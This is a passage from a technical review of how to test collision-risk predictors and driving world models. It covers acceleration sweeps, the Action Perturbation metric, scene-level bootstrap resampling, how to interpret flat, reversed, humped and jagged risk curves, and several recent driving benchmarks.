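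A threshold between 0.52 and 0.55 would make C's veto correct in this scene. The same threshold would work in other scenes only if the same output corresponded to the same true risk in every scene, and good ranking does not guarantee that. *Risk-Triggered Search* trained a risk head for Push-T, a block-pushing task, that reached a within-scene AUROC of 0.985, although few of its test states contained both safe and hazardous candidates. With a threshold set to pass all 242 safe plans proposed by the system's own policy, the risk head caught only 3.5% of the hazardous candidates. Another threshold caught 96.5% but rejected 17 of the safe plans.

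Khanzada and colleagues ran into C's problem in driving. They added a safety margin wide enough to cover the model's overestimates of clearance in about 95% of validation scenes. With the resulting 7.5 m margin, the guard rejected every alternative to the expert's action in all 88 scenes.

### The Action Perturbation metric

C's fault shows up when the tester compares predicted changes with true changes. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, built a metric on this idea for robot world models. They start the simulator twice from the same state, with the original actions and with the first action slightly changed. Let Δ be the difference between the two true outcomes and Δ̂ the difference between the two predicted ones. For a single nudge, the Action Perturbation metric is

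AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

When averaging, they weight each nudge by the size of its true effect. The denominators then cancel, which leaves the total error divided by the total true change:

AP = Σ ‖Δ̂_i − Δ_i‖ / Σ ‖Δ_i‖.

An exact model scores 0, and a model that ignores the nudge scores 1. Any constant error in the predicted state cancels out because each Δ is a difference.

The last row of the opening table applies this formula to collision risk, with holding speed as the original action. Gaggar and colleagues did not use the formula this way. C's score of 0.90 shows that it is barely better than a predictor that ignores the action, a weakness that its perfect ranking did not show.

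Their experiment asked how training data affects AP. They took TD-MPC2, an existing robot-control system with a learned world model, and retrained only the part that predicts the next state. They did this three times, each with 100,000 recorded steps:

- **Uniform coverage:** movements over an even grid of the workspace.
- **Expert demonstrations:** successful runs by a trained controller.
- **Noisy demonstrations:** runs by the same controller with random noise added to its actions.

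The test used 50 fixed trajectories for each of two tasks, pushing a cube to a target (Push) and inserting a peg into a box (Peg). It nudged the action in eight random directions at each of 86 starting states per trajectory, for a total of 34,400 nudges per task. The table gives the results five steps after a nudge of size 0.2.

| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
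|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Noisy demonstrations | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |

Gaggar and colleagues report that adding noise improved AP by about 16% on Push and 48% on Peg, while state error stayed similar. However, the table gives improvements of 14% and 46%, and state error on Peg also fell by about a fifth. Noise still improved AP on Peg more than it improved state error.

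The Peg result holds at every horizon tested, from one step to ten. On Push, noisy demonstrations gave a better AP than clean ones only at three to five steps. At one step, their AP was 1.31, worse than the 0.76 for clean demonstrations, so the 16% depends on the chosen horizon.

AP doesn't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. A model that predicts every effect at twice its true size would still rank the actions correctly, but it scores 1, the same as a model that ignores the action. A model that predicts every effect at the right size but in the wrong direction scores 2. Gaggar and colleagues trace most scores above 1 to predicted effects two to five times too large, so the 1.39 on Peg doesn't mean that a planner would choose worse than at random.

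The metric also requires resetting the world exactly, so it can only be used in simulation. Gaggar and colleagues call the link between action sensitivity and useful planning an open question, and their experiment did not test whether a lower AP led to better plans.

### How many scenes, and how to count them

All these scores vary from scene to scene, so a test needs many scenes and an estimate of the uncertainty. The common mistake is to treat every candidate as an independent observation, even though six candidates at the same junction share the same traffic and perception errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for grouped questions in language-model tests widened standard errors by up to a factor of three.

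If each scene has k candidates whose errors have a correlation r, the standard error of an average grows by the factor

√(1 + (k − 1)r).

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.9 for six candidates and 3 for seventeen.

Resampling whole scenes accounts for this without estimating r. If the test has 200 scenes, the tester draws 200 of them at random with replacement, keeps all the candidates from each, and recalculates the score. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and uses the range of the middle 95% of scores as the confidence interval. To compare two predictors, the tester calculates the difference between their scores in each resample, using the same scenes for both.

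Khanzada and colleagues resampled this way 2,000 times, treating their dataset as 606 scenes rather than 7,878 trajectories. Even 606 may overstate the number of independent samples, because the scenes come from only 167 clusters of similar routes. Resampling whole clusters would be more cautious.

The intervals in *Risk-Triggered Search* give an idea of how many scenes a test needs. In evaluations of the same size, 128 states with 17 plans each, only 56 TwoRoom states and 19 Reacher states contained both safe and hazardous plans. If the comparison of inputs rested on the same states, the widths of its intervals imply that the AUROC of the best head varied between states with a standard deviation of about 0.2. To pin down an average to within 0.03, a test would then need

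(1.96 × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 170

scenes with both outcomes. At the TwoRoom rate that means testing about 390 scenes, and at the Reacher rate about 1,150.

An overall average can also hide the cases that matter most, so results should be broken down by type of scene. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Futures Are Enough?*, tested a driving world model on 256 recorded moments. One test measured how often the model's prediction matched the recorded future more closely when given the recorded action than when given any of fifteen other actions. The rate was 47% overall, 66% for left turns and 73% for right turns, but only 46% for accelerating and 35% for braking. The average therefore overstates how useful the model is for choosing accelerations. The right-turn figure is based on just 22 moments, so each score should be reported with the number of scenes of that type.

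In *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Bae and Kim (2026) break results down by how unusual the action is. They measure how far each candidate path lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data, then sort the paths into common, rare and outside the training range, with 450 test cases in each group. The cut-offs are percentiles of that distance among the training paths: common paths fall within the 90th, rare paths between the 95th and 99th, and paths outside the training range beyond the 99th. A tester could sort the candidates of an acceleration sweep in the same way, so that good scores for gentle braking don't hide bad ones for an emergency stop.

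## How should a flat, reversed or uneven risk curve be read?

A poor score on an acceleration sweep can come from the scene or the reference curve as well as from the predictor. A flat risk curve is correct on an empty road, and the true risk can rise as the ego vehicle brakes harder if a car is close behind. The table lists the main explanations for each shape.

| Shape of the risk curve | Correct if | Faulty if | Check |
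|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near 0 | No candidate leads to a conflict | The model ignores the action, or its output is stuck near 0 | Use a scene with a steep reference curve and record the raw score |
| Flat near 1 | No braking or acceleration prevents the collision | The model ignores the action, or its output is stuck near 1 | Calculate whether the hardest possible braking avoids contact |
| Reversed | A car follows closely, or the ego vehicle is already in the path of crossing traffic | The model has learned that braking accompanies danger | Move the following car further back |
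| Humped | Crossing traffic leaves a safe gap before it and another after it | The model treats mild braking as a sign of danger | Change the arrival time of the crossing car |
| Jagged | Several gaps in traffic alternate with conflicts | The output contains random noise, or some candidates lie outside the training data | Repeat the sweep with new random seeds |

### Flat curves

A flat curve counts against a predictor only where the reference curve is steep. Qu and colleagues illustrate this with two recorded scenes. In one, the ego vehicle drives through a junction at 11.6 m/s with vehicles on both sides and pedestrians ahead to the right, but no collision is imminent. The risk head's predicted collision probability averaged less than 0.025 over the horizon for each of the 270 candidates the planner scored. In the other scene, the ego vehicle approaches a vehicle in its lane at 8.7 m/s.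 The recorded driver kept accelerating and hit it 1.6 s later. The same risk head predicted a collision probability that rose to 0.33 just before impact for the driver's actions, but was at most 0.001 for the planner's plan, which braked. A tester with only the junction scene could not have distinguished this risk head from one that ignores the action.

The reference curve can be wrongly flat if the reference assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. It then assigns zero risk to every candidate action that leaves the ego vehicle no faster than that car. By Laughter's calculation, 7.6% of the recorded moments in which the follower was no faster than the leader would have ended in contact if the leader had suddenly braked.

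When the reference curve is steep and the predicted curve is flat at a middling value, the model probably isn't using the action and is predicting the scene's average risk, as Predictor A did. In *RISE* (2026), a driving model trained without counterfactual examples ranked hazardous cases above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52 on a counterfactual test set. A model that doesn't use the action would score about the same, but AUROC alone doesn't show whether the individual curves are flat.

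### Collisions that no braking can prevent

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s and a stopped car is 6 m ahead. Even braking as hard as it can, at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 9 m to stop. Every candidate in the sweep ends in a collision, so a flat curve at 1 is correct.

In robotics, a vehicle is in an inevitable collision state when no future path avoids a collision, a definition that *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) takes from Fraichard and Asama. An acceleration sweep cannot show that a vehicle is in this state because it leaves out steering. In a simulation in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023), the car ahead braked at 7 m/s² when the gap was 26 m. The following car needed 42.3 m to avoid a collision by braking, but it steered around the car ahead and finished its merge.

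A simple calculation identifies scenes where braking cannot prevent a collision. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited pedestrians and parked cars into real camera recordings, placing them on the ego vehicle's path, 0.5 to 2 s ahead. They tested six models that plan a path from camera images, and most barely reacted. To check whether this was because the collisions were unavoidable, they excluded scenes where even braking at 8 m/s² would not prevent one. The results barely changed.

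A likely reason is that the cars could have braked in time for all but the closest objects. A car moving at a constant v m/s reaches a stationary object vτ metres away in τ seconds. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs v²/16 metres to stop, so it hits the object only if v exceeds 16τ. That threshold is 8 m/s (29 km/h) for an object half a second away and 58 km/h for one a second away, and the recorded cars were doing 40 km/h at most.

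Such scenes should also be rare in ordinary traffic. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates that a skilled, attentive driver would fail to avoid a collision in about 8 of every 10,000 simulated scenarios in which the car ahead slows down, and in about 2 of every 1,000 in which another vehicle cuts in. If a predictor gives flat curves near 1 for many randomly chosen scenes, the cause is more likely to be the predictor than the scenes.

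Even a correct flat curve can mislead a planner. In the example with the stopped car, braking at 8 m/s² lowers the impact speed from 12 to 6.9 m/s and removes two thirds of the impact energy, but the collision probability is 1 either way. A second sweep that records predicted impact speed would distinguish the candidate actions. Theodoridis and colleagues report contact speed when a model reacts but still collides. One model, Alpamayo 1.5, reduced contact speed by up to 10 km/h.

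A risk curve can be high overall and still vary between actions. In one simulated scene from Qu and colleagues, another vehicle was alongside the ego vehicle and about to cut in. Predicted risk, averaged over the horizon, ranged from 0.39 to 0.78 across the candidate paths. The planner stayed in its lane, at the edge of the candidate area farthest from the other vehicle, where predicted risk was lowest.

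### Outputs stuck near 0 or 1

Most risk predictors first compute a raw score x, called a logit, which can be any number. They then squash it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This function is steep in the middle and almost level at the ends. Raising x from −1 to 1 raises p from 0.27 to 0.73, but raising x from 7 to 9 raises p only from 0.9991 to 0.9999. A predictor is saturated when its outputs are close to 0 or 1, and its risk curve can then look flat even though the raw score responds to the action.

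A confident predictor should be expected to saturate. When Qu and colleagues gave their risk head the actions recorded before real collisions in their data, the median predicted probability stayed near zero until about 2.2 s before impact and reached 1 once the impact was inside the 1.6 s horizon. A sweep over actions at a moment close to impact might therefore produce a curve that is mostly flat near 1.

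Repeating the sweep on the raw score can reveal a response to the action that is too small to see in the probabilities. Suppose a predictor's raw scores are all 12 lower than those of the correct curve in the car-following example. Its probabilities never exceed 0.003, so they all round to 0.00, but its raw score still rises by about 10 between braking at 3 m/s² and accelerating at 2 m/s². The predictor responds correctly to the action, but its overall level is wrong, and adding 12 to every raw score would fix it. Without this correction, the risk term in a planner with a risk weight of 50 differs by at most 0.15 points between candidates, so in practice the planner is using a flat predictor.

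If the raw score is flat too, the model is not using the action. A tiny slope is not enough to show otherwise, since almost any network's output changes a little when an input changes. The tester should convert the reference to raw scores with x = ln(p / (1 − p)), then compare its rise with the model's. Qu and colleagues weight collisions by 20 in training, but this does not affect the comparison because it adds the same amount, ln 20 or about 3, to every raw score.

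Testers need to save the raw score before the model converts it to a probability, since rounding can make the score impossible to recover. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, every raw score above about 17 becomes a probability of exactly 1. In the half-precision format that many networks use for speed, this happens above about 8.

A predictor that gives a probability for each future step can also help separate candidates that all end at 1, because a later collision usually leaves more room to act. The predicted timing may be rough, though. In the recorded collisions of Qu and colleagues, from 1.4 s before impact onwards, the head's probability exceeded 0.5 by the end of the horizon in at least 92% of events. But between 1.0 and 0.5 s before impact, it passed 0.5 by the step of the actual collision in only 54% to 57% of events, so the head predicted many collisions to happen later than they did.

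### Reversed curves and the car behind

A reversed curve may come from the correlation between braking and danger in recorded driving, but hard braking can also cause a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle and a follower both travel at 20 m/s with 10 m between them. The follower's driver takes 1.5 s to react, then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at b m/s², then after those 1.5 s the gap is (10 − 1.125b) m and the follower is closing at 1.5b m/s.

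- **Braking at 2 m/s²:** the gap is 7.75 m and the closing speed 3 m/s. The follower's harder braking removes that difference in another 0.75 s, and the gap never falls below 6.6 m.
- **Braking at 6 m/s²:** the gap is 3.25 m and the closing speed 9 m/s. Both cars now brake equally hard, so the closing speed stays at 9 m/s and the follower hits the ego vehicle after about 1.9 s.

For b below 6, the smallest gap is

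10 − 1.125b − (1.5b)² / (2(6 − b)),

which reaches zero at b = 60/16.75, or about 3.6 m/s². On an otherwise empty road, the reference curve is therefore 1 for braking harder than 3.6 m/s² and 0 for everything else. A predictor that reproduced it would fail a test of braking monotonicity.

Adding the slower car from the earlier example, 25 m ahead at a steady 12 m/s, makes risk high at both ends of the curve and low in the middle. Over 4 s, braking more gently than 0.875 m/s² leads to a collision with the car ahead, braking harder than 3.6 m/s² leads to a collision with the car behind, and anything between is safe. A grid that stopped at −3 m/s² would miss the rise in risk from hard braking.

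Other work supports the physics. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) analysed emergency braking in lines of two and three cars and found that the range of safe starting conditions shrinks rapidly if the lead car brakes harder than its follower. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) adds that reaction delays accumulate along a line of cars, so the first follower may stop in time and a later one may not. Regulators also treat the danger as real. According to Claims Journal (2024), the US road-safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry into 250,712 Honda vehicles after complaints about their automatic emergency brakes, and said unintended activation can increase the risk of a collision. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the opening notice of an investigation, lists 106 reports. Such complaints don't show how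 often a needless stop leads to a crash.

The tester can check whether a reversed curve is genuine by moving the following vehicle back to 40 m. At that distance, braking at up to 8 m/s² doesn't lead to contact, so the predicted risk of braking should drop to zero. If it stays high, the model has probably learned the correlation between braking and collisions.

The tester should also check whether the predictor can detect the follower. A predictor with a single forward camera can't detect a car behind it. In the CARLA simulator, the bird's-eye picture that Qu and colleagues' model receives extends only about 8 m behind the ego vehicle, so a follower 10 m back would be outside it. Such a model can at best average over the cars that might be there, which makes a strongly reversed curve in one particular scene hard to justify. A reversal is even less plausible given the short horizon of Qu and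 colleagues' model, because within 1.6 s the follower in the example makes contact only if the ego vehicle brakes harder than about 7.8 m/s².

A simulator can also create a false reversal. If it replays recorded traffic, the follower never brakes and, after 3.2 s, hits even an ego vehicle that slows at 2 m/s². Qu and colleagues therefore dropped their training penalty against reversed predictions when training their planner in MetaDrive, where the traffic is replayed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits replayed futures to about a second after the action changes, because drivers take about that long to react. In the rear-traffic example, a replayed follower and a reacting one behave identically for the first 1.5 s, so a reference from replayed traffic is reliable for that long and increasingly unreliable afterwards.

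### Humped curves and crossing traffic

At a crossing, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision by passing first or by waiting, and the candidates in between are the dangerous ones. Suppose it approaches at 10 m/s. Its front is 20 m from the conflict zone, the patch of road that both vehicles will use, and it has to travel 28 m before its rear clears the zone. Another car occupies the zone from 2.3 to 3.3 s.

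The ego vehicle must either accelerate at 1.9 m/s² or more to clear the zone by 2.3 s (23 + 2.645a ≥ 28), or brake at 2.4 m/s² or more to stay out until 3.3 s (33 − 5.445b ≤ 20). Every candidate between those two values collides, so gentle braking is no safer than not braking.

With some uncertainty about the other car, gentle braking is worse than none. Let the other car arrive early or late by an amount that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 s. If the ego vehicle enters the zone at t_in and leaves it at t_out, the collision risk is

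R = Φ((t_out − 2.3)/σ) − Φ((t_in − 3.3)/σ).

| Candidate (m/s²) | Ego vehicle in the zone | If the other car is on time | Risk with uncertain timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Never: stops 3.3 m short | Safe | 0 |
| −2 | From 2.76 s: stops inside | Collision | 0.86 |
| −1 | 2.25 to 3.37 s | Collision | 0.97 |
| 0 | 2.00 to 2.80 s | Collision | 0.84 |
| +1 | 1.83 to 2.49 s | Collision | 0.65 |
| +2 | 1.71 to 2.28 s | Safe, by 0.02 s | 0.48 |
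| +3 | 1.61 to 2.12 s | Safe | 0.36 |

Risk peaks at −1 m/s² because a slower car takes longer to pass through the zone. Braking at 2 m/s² creates a different problem because the ego vehicle stops in the other car's path.

Puphal, Probst and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins*, observed this kind of crash in simulation. Their comparison planner, an extended car-following model, decided to turn into a stream of cars, could not accelerate fast enough through the bend, then changed its decision and braked. If it stopped in the path of traffic, a car hit it. Accidents happened in 37% of the runs. Braking is often the wrong response once a vehicle is inside the conflict zone, so a reversed curve can be correct. Under the rule given in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020), a vehicle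 warned that another is running a red light should brake if it has not reached the conflict zone and accelerate if it is already inside.

A genuine hump in the risk curve moves when the other car's timing changes, so a hump that stays in place comes from the model. If the other car arrives one second later, for example, holding speed becomes safe and braking at 0.9 to 2.5 m/s² leads to a collision instead.

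Humps also cause trouble for planners that search for or average candidate actions. Puphal and colleagues' planner improves a speed profile in small steps, so it can get stuck on one side of a hump. To reduce this risk, it starts from several different speeds and also tries stopping, holding speed and accelerating. Qu and colleagues' planner averages its best candidates, and they note that the average can score lower than the best candidate. In the crossing example, averaging braking and accelerating at 3 m/s² gives holding speed, which causes a collision.

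### Where braking monotonicity is a valid criterion

Braking monotonicity is a reasonable requirement when the only conflict is with something ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and nobody is close behind. Qu and colleagues' simulated data support it in this case. In situations where an expert driver would brake for a hazard ahead, the collision rate over the next 1.6 s was roughly half as high when the vehicle braked as when it did not. This is an average over many scenes, so braking may not have helped in every one.

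Requiring predicted risk to fall with braking is not a valid pass criterion for the other scenes. The correct curve in the crossing table violates this criterion on four of six steps, so a predictor that met it there would be wrong. The tester should calculate the reference curve first and require predicted risk to fall with braking only where the reference falls. The wrong-sign share V already works this way.

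Related assumptions about safety also have exceptions. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, studied a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle. They constructed counterexamples to two natural assumptions, that starting further from the obstacle is never less safe and that starting slower is never less safe. Both assumptions concern the car's distance and speed rather than its candidate action.

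In the distance example, the car travels at 11 m/s, checks for the obstacle once per second, and brakes at 10 m/s² whenever it detects it. The probability of detection is 1 − d/20 at a distance of d metres, so the detector works better close up. The car has a 30% chance of detecting the obstacle in time for its first, decisive braking from 14 m, and a 35% chance from 13 m. The overall probability of stopping safely is 0.2955 from 14 m and 0.315 from 13 m, so the closer start is safer. With a detector whose performance falls off half as steeply, the further start becomes the safer one.

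In the speed example, the obstacle is 20 m away and the detection chance is always 50%. The system brakes at 10 m/s² within 11 m of the obstacle but at only 3 m/s² beyond that. A car at 9 m/s reaches the 11 m mark after one second and can then brake fully. A car at 8 m/s is still at 12 m or more, gets only weak braking, and is too close a second later if it was unlucky. The faster car stops safely with probability 0.5 and the slower one with probability 0.344.

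Both exceptions arise at a boundary where the system's behaviour changes abruptly. Cleaveland and colleagues also checked a small model of the braking system, in which the assumptions held completely for 15 of the 17 pairs of states they compared. The other two pairs were probably close to such boundaries. An acceleration sweep could show a similar abrupt change if another controller takes over after the candidate action. For example, gentle braking might keep the vehicle just outside the range at which its emergency brake fires, and so delay the hard braking it needs.

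### Jagged curves

If the predictor uses random numbers, for example because the tester left dropout on, some of the curve's variation is noise. Where the true curve is flat, about half the steps will go in the wrong direction from noise alone.

Repeating the sweep with new random seeds shows whether bumps in the risk curve are noise, since the old seed would only reproduce them. Averaging over 25 seeds reduces the noise to a fifth of its single-seed level.

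A simulated reference has sampling noise too. Cleaveland and colleagues ran 300 simulated emergency stops and counted 20 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.10 for the true crash rate. If two neighbouring candidate actions had true risks of 0.06 and 0.08, estimates from 300 independent runs of each would come out in the wrong order about one time in six.

Bumps in a risk curve that persist across new seeds may be real. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 60 m from a conflict zone, and must travel 68 m to clear it. Two other cars occupy the zone from 4.7 to 5.2 s and from 6.2 to 6.7 s. Constant accelerations of −0.5, 0.5 and 2 m/s² are safe, but 0 and 1 m/s² are not, so risk rises and falls twice as acceleration increases. A smooth curve would be wrong here, and a coarse grid of accelerations could miss a safe gap.

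If neither noise nor traffic explains the bumps, the candidates may lie outside the training data. The resulting errors tend to appear at the ends of the grid, where recorded examples are scarce, and often at the same accelerations in many scenes. Retraining the network from different random starting values can help check this. The two networks should roughly agree where there is plenty of data, and will often disagree where there is little.

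An otherwise sloping curve can be flat at one end simply because the model limits its acceleration input. Many driving models restrict this input to a fixed range, so every candidate beyond the limit gives the same output.

### Strong responses that are wrong

A predictor can be dangerous even if it responds strongly, in the right direction and at every step. In the car-following example, the true gap is 25 m. If the model misjudges it as 49 m but does everything else correctly, its risk curve keeps the correct shape but shifts by 3 m/s².

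| Candidate acceleration (m/s²) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risk | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.450 | 0.809 | 0.970 | 0.998 |
| Predicted risk | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.450 |

This predictor has no wrong-sign steps, perfect rank agreement and a within-scene AUROC of 1. Yet a system that vetoes actions with a predicted risk above 0.3 would let the vehicle accelerate at 1 m/s², which has a true risk of 0.97. The error shows in the position of the steepest part of the curve, which is near −0.9 m/s² in the correct curve and near +2.1 m/s² in the predicted one. The error comes from the model's perception of distance, so more training on varied actions would not fix it.

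Another predictor might have learned only that more acceleration means more risk, whatever the traffic. It would rank every candidate correctly behind a slower car, so it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of such scenes. The rear-traffic and crossing scenes reveal its error. In the crossing example, it would rate braking at 1 m/s² as safer than accelerating at 3 m/s², although the true risk is 0.97 for braking and 0.36 for accelerating.

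## How well do driving models predict actions the driver did not take?

No published study seems to have varied the acceleration input to a trained collision-risk predictor across a range of values. Qu and colleagues, for example, tested their risk head on recorded collisions, using the actions the drivers took. Of the closest experiments, some vary the acceleration but test models that predict something other than collision probability, and others test collision predictors but vary something else.

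### The closest experiment to an acceleration sweep

Khanzada and colleagues come closest to answering this question with the thirteen simulated futures they recorded for each scene. Three futures begin with the brake pressed to at least 30%, 50% or 100%, and three begin with the throttle pressed to at least 30%, 50% or 80%. After each action, the expert driver takes over again. The researchers trained models to predict six outcomes of each action, none of which is a collision probability: the shortest time to collision, the smallest distance to a relevant road user, the distance travelled forward, the jerk, the peak acceleration and the peak turning rate.

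The table gives the errors on 87 test scenes. The middle column averages the six outcomes after scaling them to a common size.

| What the model receives | Error over six outcomes | Error in the ego vehicle's path |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate action only | 0.609 | 4.90 m |
| Scene history only | 0.583 | 4.24 m |
| History and action | 0.504 | 2.20 m |

The history-only model gives all thirteen candidates the same prediction, so it is a state-only predictor. Adding the action cut its path error by 48% but its outcome error by only 14%. The 14% is hard to interpret because four of the six outcomes describe the ego vehicle's own motion. A model can improve on those by learning what the pedals do, without learning how braking changes the distance to the car ahead. Adding images from six cameras lowered the outcome error to 0.501, which is not a significant improvement.

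The throttle half of the experiment also doesn't test acceleration alone, because its actions straighten the steering wheel. On a bend, the car both speeds up and leaves its lane. The braking actions keep the expert's steering, so they isolate the change in speed better.

Khanzada and colleagues reran each route from its start instead of restoring a saved moment, so the traffic at the decision point could differ slightly between runs. They compared the driving before that point across runs and checked whether a classifier could predict the upcoming action from it. After these and other checks, 7,878 of the 24,116 attempted runs were usable. The researchers still don't claim that the thirteen runs are in exactly the same state at the decision point.

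### What would happen, and what would have happened

The question "What happens if the ego vehicle brakes here?" can mean two things. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a side street hidden behind a parked van. The probabilities below are invented.

| Hidden situation | Probability beforehand | If the ego vehicle holds its speed | If it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No car comes | 95% | Safe | Safe |
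| A car pulls out slowly | 3% | Collision | Safe |
| A car pulls out quickly | 2% | Collision | Collision |

Before anyone knows what is behind the van, the collision risk is 5% if the driver holds speed and 2% if the driver brakes. These are the effects of an intervention, meaning an action imposed on the situation as far as it is known. A planner needs these figures because it must choose an action before the outcome is known.

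Suppose the driver held speed and crashed, and an accident reviewer asks whether braking would have prevented it. This question is a counterfactual because it is about a particular episode that has already happened. The chance of a crash under braking is no longer 2%, because the crash rules out the first row. If the reviewer knows only that a crash happened, the chance that it would have happened under braking too is 2/(3 + 2), or 40%. That chance is zero if the dashcam shows the other car pulling out slowly, and 100% if it shows the car pulling out quickly.

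Write w for the hidden situation, H for the history up to the decision, F for what was recorded afterwards, and c(w, a) for the outcome of action a in situation w, with 1 for a collision and 0 for none. The two answers are

- **intervention:** Σ_w P(w | H) c(w, a)
- **counterfactual:** Σ_w P(w | H, F) c(w, a).

The two calculations differ only in the evidence they use about w. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* takes the second from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divides it into three steps: inferring the hidden situation from everything recorded (abduction), replacing the action, and predicting the outcome in that same situation.

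An acceleration sweep tests predictions about interventions, so its reference curve needs many simulated runs with varying traffic. Rerunning an episode once cannot show that a predicted collision risk of 2% was wrong. Rerunning many scenes once each can still test a predictor on average, since collisions should occur in about 2% of the cases where it predicts a 2% risk.

### Rerunning the same episode in a simulator

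The August 2026 benchmark in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* tests the accident reviewer's question. It contains 186 cases in the CARLA simulator. In each case, another car emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead. Both vehicles follow fixed scripts, so the researchers could run the same world three times:

1. The ego vehicle follows its original path and the event happens. This run serves as the recording.
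2. The ego vehicle moves faster, moves slower or stops, and everything else repeats. This run gives the correct answer.
3. The ego vehicle moves as in the second run, but the event never happens.

The researchers tested two video world models, Vista and DrivingWorld. Each received the first 1.5 s of the recording and the new path, and generated the next second of video. The score compares this video with the second and third runs. It is 1 if the video matches the correct answer, 0 if it matches the run without the event, and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both.

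| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, with the later recording | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with the later recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Most direct predictions looked more like a world in which the event never happened. To address this, the researchers give the model the part of the recording that follows the decision. Their method estimates the distance of every pixel in those frames, turns the pixels into coloured points in space, and redraws them from where the camera would have been on the new path. The world model then fills in whatever the original camera did not record. The method needs no retraining and takes about 90 s per case with Vista, compared with 47 s for a direct prediction.

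The low direct scores are not evidence that these models are bad for planning. In the side-street cases, nothing in the first 1.5 s reveals that the car will emerge. If a perfect model for planning gave the car a 30% chance of emerging, the car would emerge in 30% of the model's videos, and the model would score about 0.3 on average. A planner can't use the remedy, because it requires footage of events that haven't happened yet.

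The score is also fairly lenient. When the researchers supplied footage from a different case with a similar event, the models still scored 0.62 and 0.64, nearly as high as with the right footage, although a separate measure of visual difference detected the substitution. The speed changes are unrealistic too. From the first new frame, the ego vehicle covers 1.6 times, 0.4 times or none of its recorded distance, so a car at 10 m/s instantly jumps to 16 m/s or stops. The benchmark tests whether the model keeps the right events when the camera moves differently, but not the effect of a feasible acceleration.

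### World models that leave out the crash

Half a second before an impact, missing information is a much less plausible explanation for a model's failure to predict the crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested models at that point in 100 real dashcam crashes. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes, GEM in 12%, and a new model trained on a mixture of accident videos and routine driving in 86%. The new model also generated collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 2% for the other two, so it was not simply adding crashes everywhere.

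Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by making the ego vehicle depart from the motion specified by its given path, for example by slowing it down. In those cases, a planner used to test what happens if the car drives on would get the predicted consequences of a different action, such as braking.

The same researchers ran a small test on a real van with two possible actions, continuing and braking. They moved a pedestrian dummy across the van's path in six trials and took ten camera frames from each, five before the dummy began to cross and five while it was crossing. For each frame, the model generated one future per action, and a formula scoring safety, progress and comfort was used to choose between them. The researchers counted the safety driver's choice as correct.

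| Stage | Correct choice | Vista | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | Continue | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing | Brake | 30% | 100% |

A system that always continued would score 100% and 0%, so Vista did only a little better. The new model made three errors, each time braking in the last frame before the dummy moved. But the sixty frames came from six similar trials, so they are not sixty independent tests. A rule that braked whenever a pedestrian stepped into the road would also have scored perfectly, so the result doesn't show whether the model can tell gentle braking from hard braking.

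### Simulated bad driving and a learned reward

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a simulator to address the same shortage of bad outcomes. It trained a world model on real driving plus 88,000 clips from CARLA, about half of them hazardous. The hazardous clips came from an agent that picked its steering and speed at random, which would be unsafe on a public road. A second network, Video2Reward, estimates CARLA's infraction score from a generated video. This score penalises collisions and other faults, such as driving far too slowly. The output is a single reward for the action rather than a collision probability.

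The reward was tested as a way to choose between actions in 300 difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real recordings. In each scene, two existing planners each proposed a path, and only one of the two paths succeeded. The table gives the benchmark's driving score, out of 100.

| How the path was chosen | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Always the first planner | 47.7 |
| Always the second planner | 47.2 |
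| Reward from Vista | 59.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| *ReSim* without simulated training data | 69.7 |
| *ReSim* | 74.1 |
| Always the better path | 94.2 |

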